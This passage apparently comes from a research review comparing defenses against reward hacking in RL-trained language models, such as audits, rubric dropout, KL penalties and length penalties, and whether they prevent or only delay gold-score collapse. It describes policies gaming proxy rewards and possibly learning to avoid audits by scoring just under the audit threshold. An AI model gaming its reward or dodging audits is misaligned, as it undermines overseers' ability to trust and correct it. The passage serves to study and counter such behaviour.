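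The targeted audits checked responses that the proxy scored much higher than a second reward model from another family did. They gave the best win rate of any partial audit, but they checked more than the planned 5% of responses because the two models' scores diverged as the policy changed. Per audit, they were about as effective as random ones. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which could mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

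Two changes that need fewer resources than an audit made the policy worse than having no audit. The win rate fell to 60.4% with a length penalty, and to 61.4% when the reward was the lower of two reward models' scores.

### Whether the fall was prevented or only postponed

To show that a method prevents the gold score from falling, researchers would have to train well past the point where the score falls without the method, and find that it holds. The gold score should come from a grader that has no part in the reward. The table shows how close each test came to meeting these conditions.

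| Method | Independent check | Gold score after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with an answer-only judge | gpt-oss-120b, during training | Collapsed |
| Rubric dropout | Claude Sonnet 4.6, every 20 steps | Fell, but by less |
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1, finished policies only | Not reported |
| Random or targeted audits | Two Gemma 4 models, finished policies only | Almost no fall, with or without audits |

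Only rubric dropout was tested in longer runs. Yang and colleagues continued the 8-billion-parameter runs for two passes through the data, or roughly 900 steps, with half the rubric hidden. The policies trained with dropout kept their lead over those trained without it, so the benefit lasted. But in science their gold scores had already fallen well below their peaks, so dropout slowed the decline without preventing it.

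The audit experiments couldn't test whether audits prevent a fall in the gold score, because even without audits it ended only 0.03 standard deviations below its peak. Audits improved the final policy, but it is unknown whether they would stop the kind of collapse that Liu and colleagues saw with answer-only LLM judges.

Longer trials would also give a policy time to find new strategies. The audit runs and most of the dropout runs ended at step 600, before the step at which scores began to climb rapidly in Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges.
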